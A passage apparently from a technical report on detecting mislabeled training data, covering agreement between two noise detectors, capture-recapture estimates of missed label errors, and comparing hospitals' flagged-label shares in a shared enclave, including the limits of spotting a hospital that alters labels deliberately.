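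On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric errors, the two totals differed by half a percentage point, but nearly a quarter of confident learning's flags were false. So similar totals don't show that the flags are correct. A checker should count how many examples both detectors flag, which a program can do without showing the checker any of them.

A large difference between the two detectors' estimates is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which detector is better. On CIFAR-100N the higher estimate was closer to the truth. The true noise rate can also lie outside the two estimates. Over the 11 settings described earlier and the two asymmetric ones, it was between them in five and above both in the other eight. Both estimates were too low on all five sets with human labels.

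The overlap can also be used to estimate how many errors both detectors missed, with the method biologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping. If each detector finds 48 wrong labels and 38 are on both lists, the estimated total is 48 × 48 / 38, or about 61. This assumes the detectors miss errors independently and the flags are correct. If there are actually 100 wrong labels, and neither detector flags 40 of them because both have learned the labeling habit behind those errors, the estimate is still about 61.

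Requiring two detectors to agree can also raise precision, because an example has to look wrong in two ways. But models trained on similar images have trouble with the same photographs, as Guo's unanimous votes showed. To check each other, two detectors should at least use different features, and preferably one set should not depend on the suspect labels.

### Comparing contributors

An enclave can run the same detector on every hospital's labels and compare the share it flags at each. Unlike the health scores in confident federated learning, these shares come from one program that no hospital controls.

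Li and colleagues found some evidence that the share of labels flagged can rank groups by noise rate, though their groups were classes, not contributors. On CIFAR-100N, after two passes of training, the share flagged in each of the 100 classes correlated with the true noise rate at 0.93 for one network and 0.84 for the other. Larson and Leach's document categories suggested the opposite. The results probably differ because the document models had learned the label errors, while the CIFAR-100N models had not yet done so that early in training. This is another reason to judge each hospital with a model that has not trained on its labels.

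With 200 scans per hospital and 9% flagged on average, a single hospital's share could easily be anywhere from 5% to 13% by chance. Suppose a hostile hospital regrades 30 of its scans. If the detector finds 72% of those changes, the hospital's flagged share rises by about 11 percentage points, which should stand out. If the hospital chooses changes of which the detector finds only a quarter, the share rises by less than 4 points, and nobody could distinguish the hospital from an honest one whose share is high by chance.

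The comparison can't reveal a mistake that all five hospitals share, such as a common misreading of the grading guide, because no hospital would stand out. An honest hospital with an old camera or unusual patients may also stand out without having made any mistakes. Before it is excluded, the enclave could measure how much its scans differ from the others', and the hospital could have a second doctor regrade a random sample of its scans. No outsider would have to see the data for the regrading, but it relies on the hospital to report the new grades truthfully.
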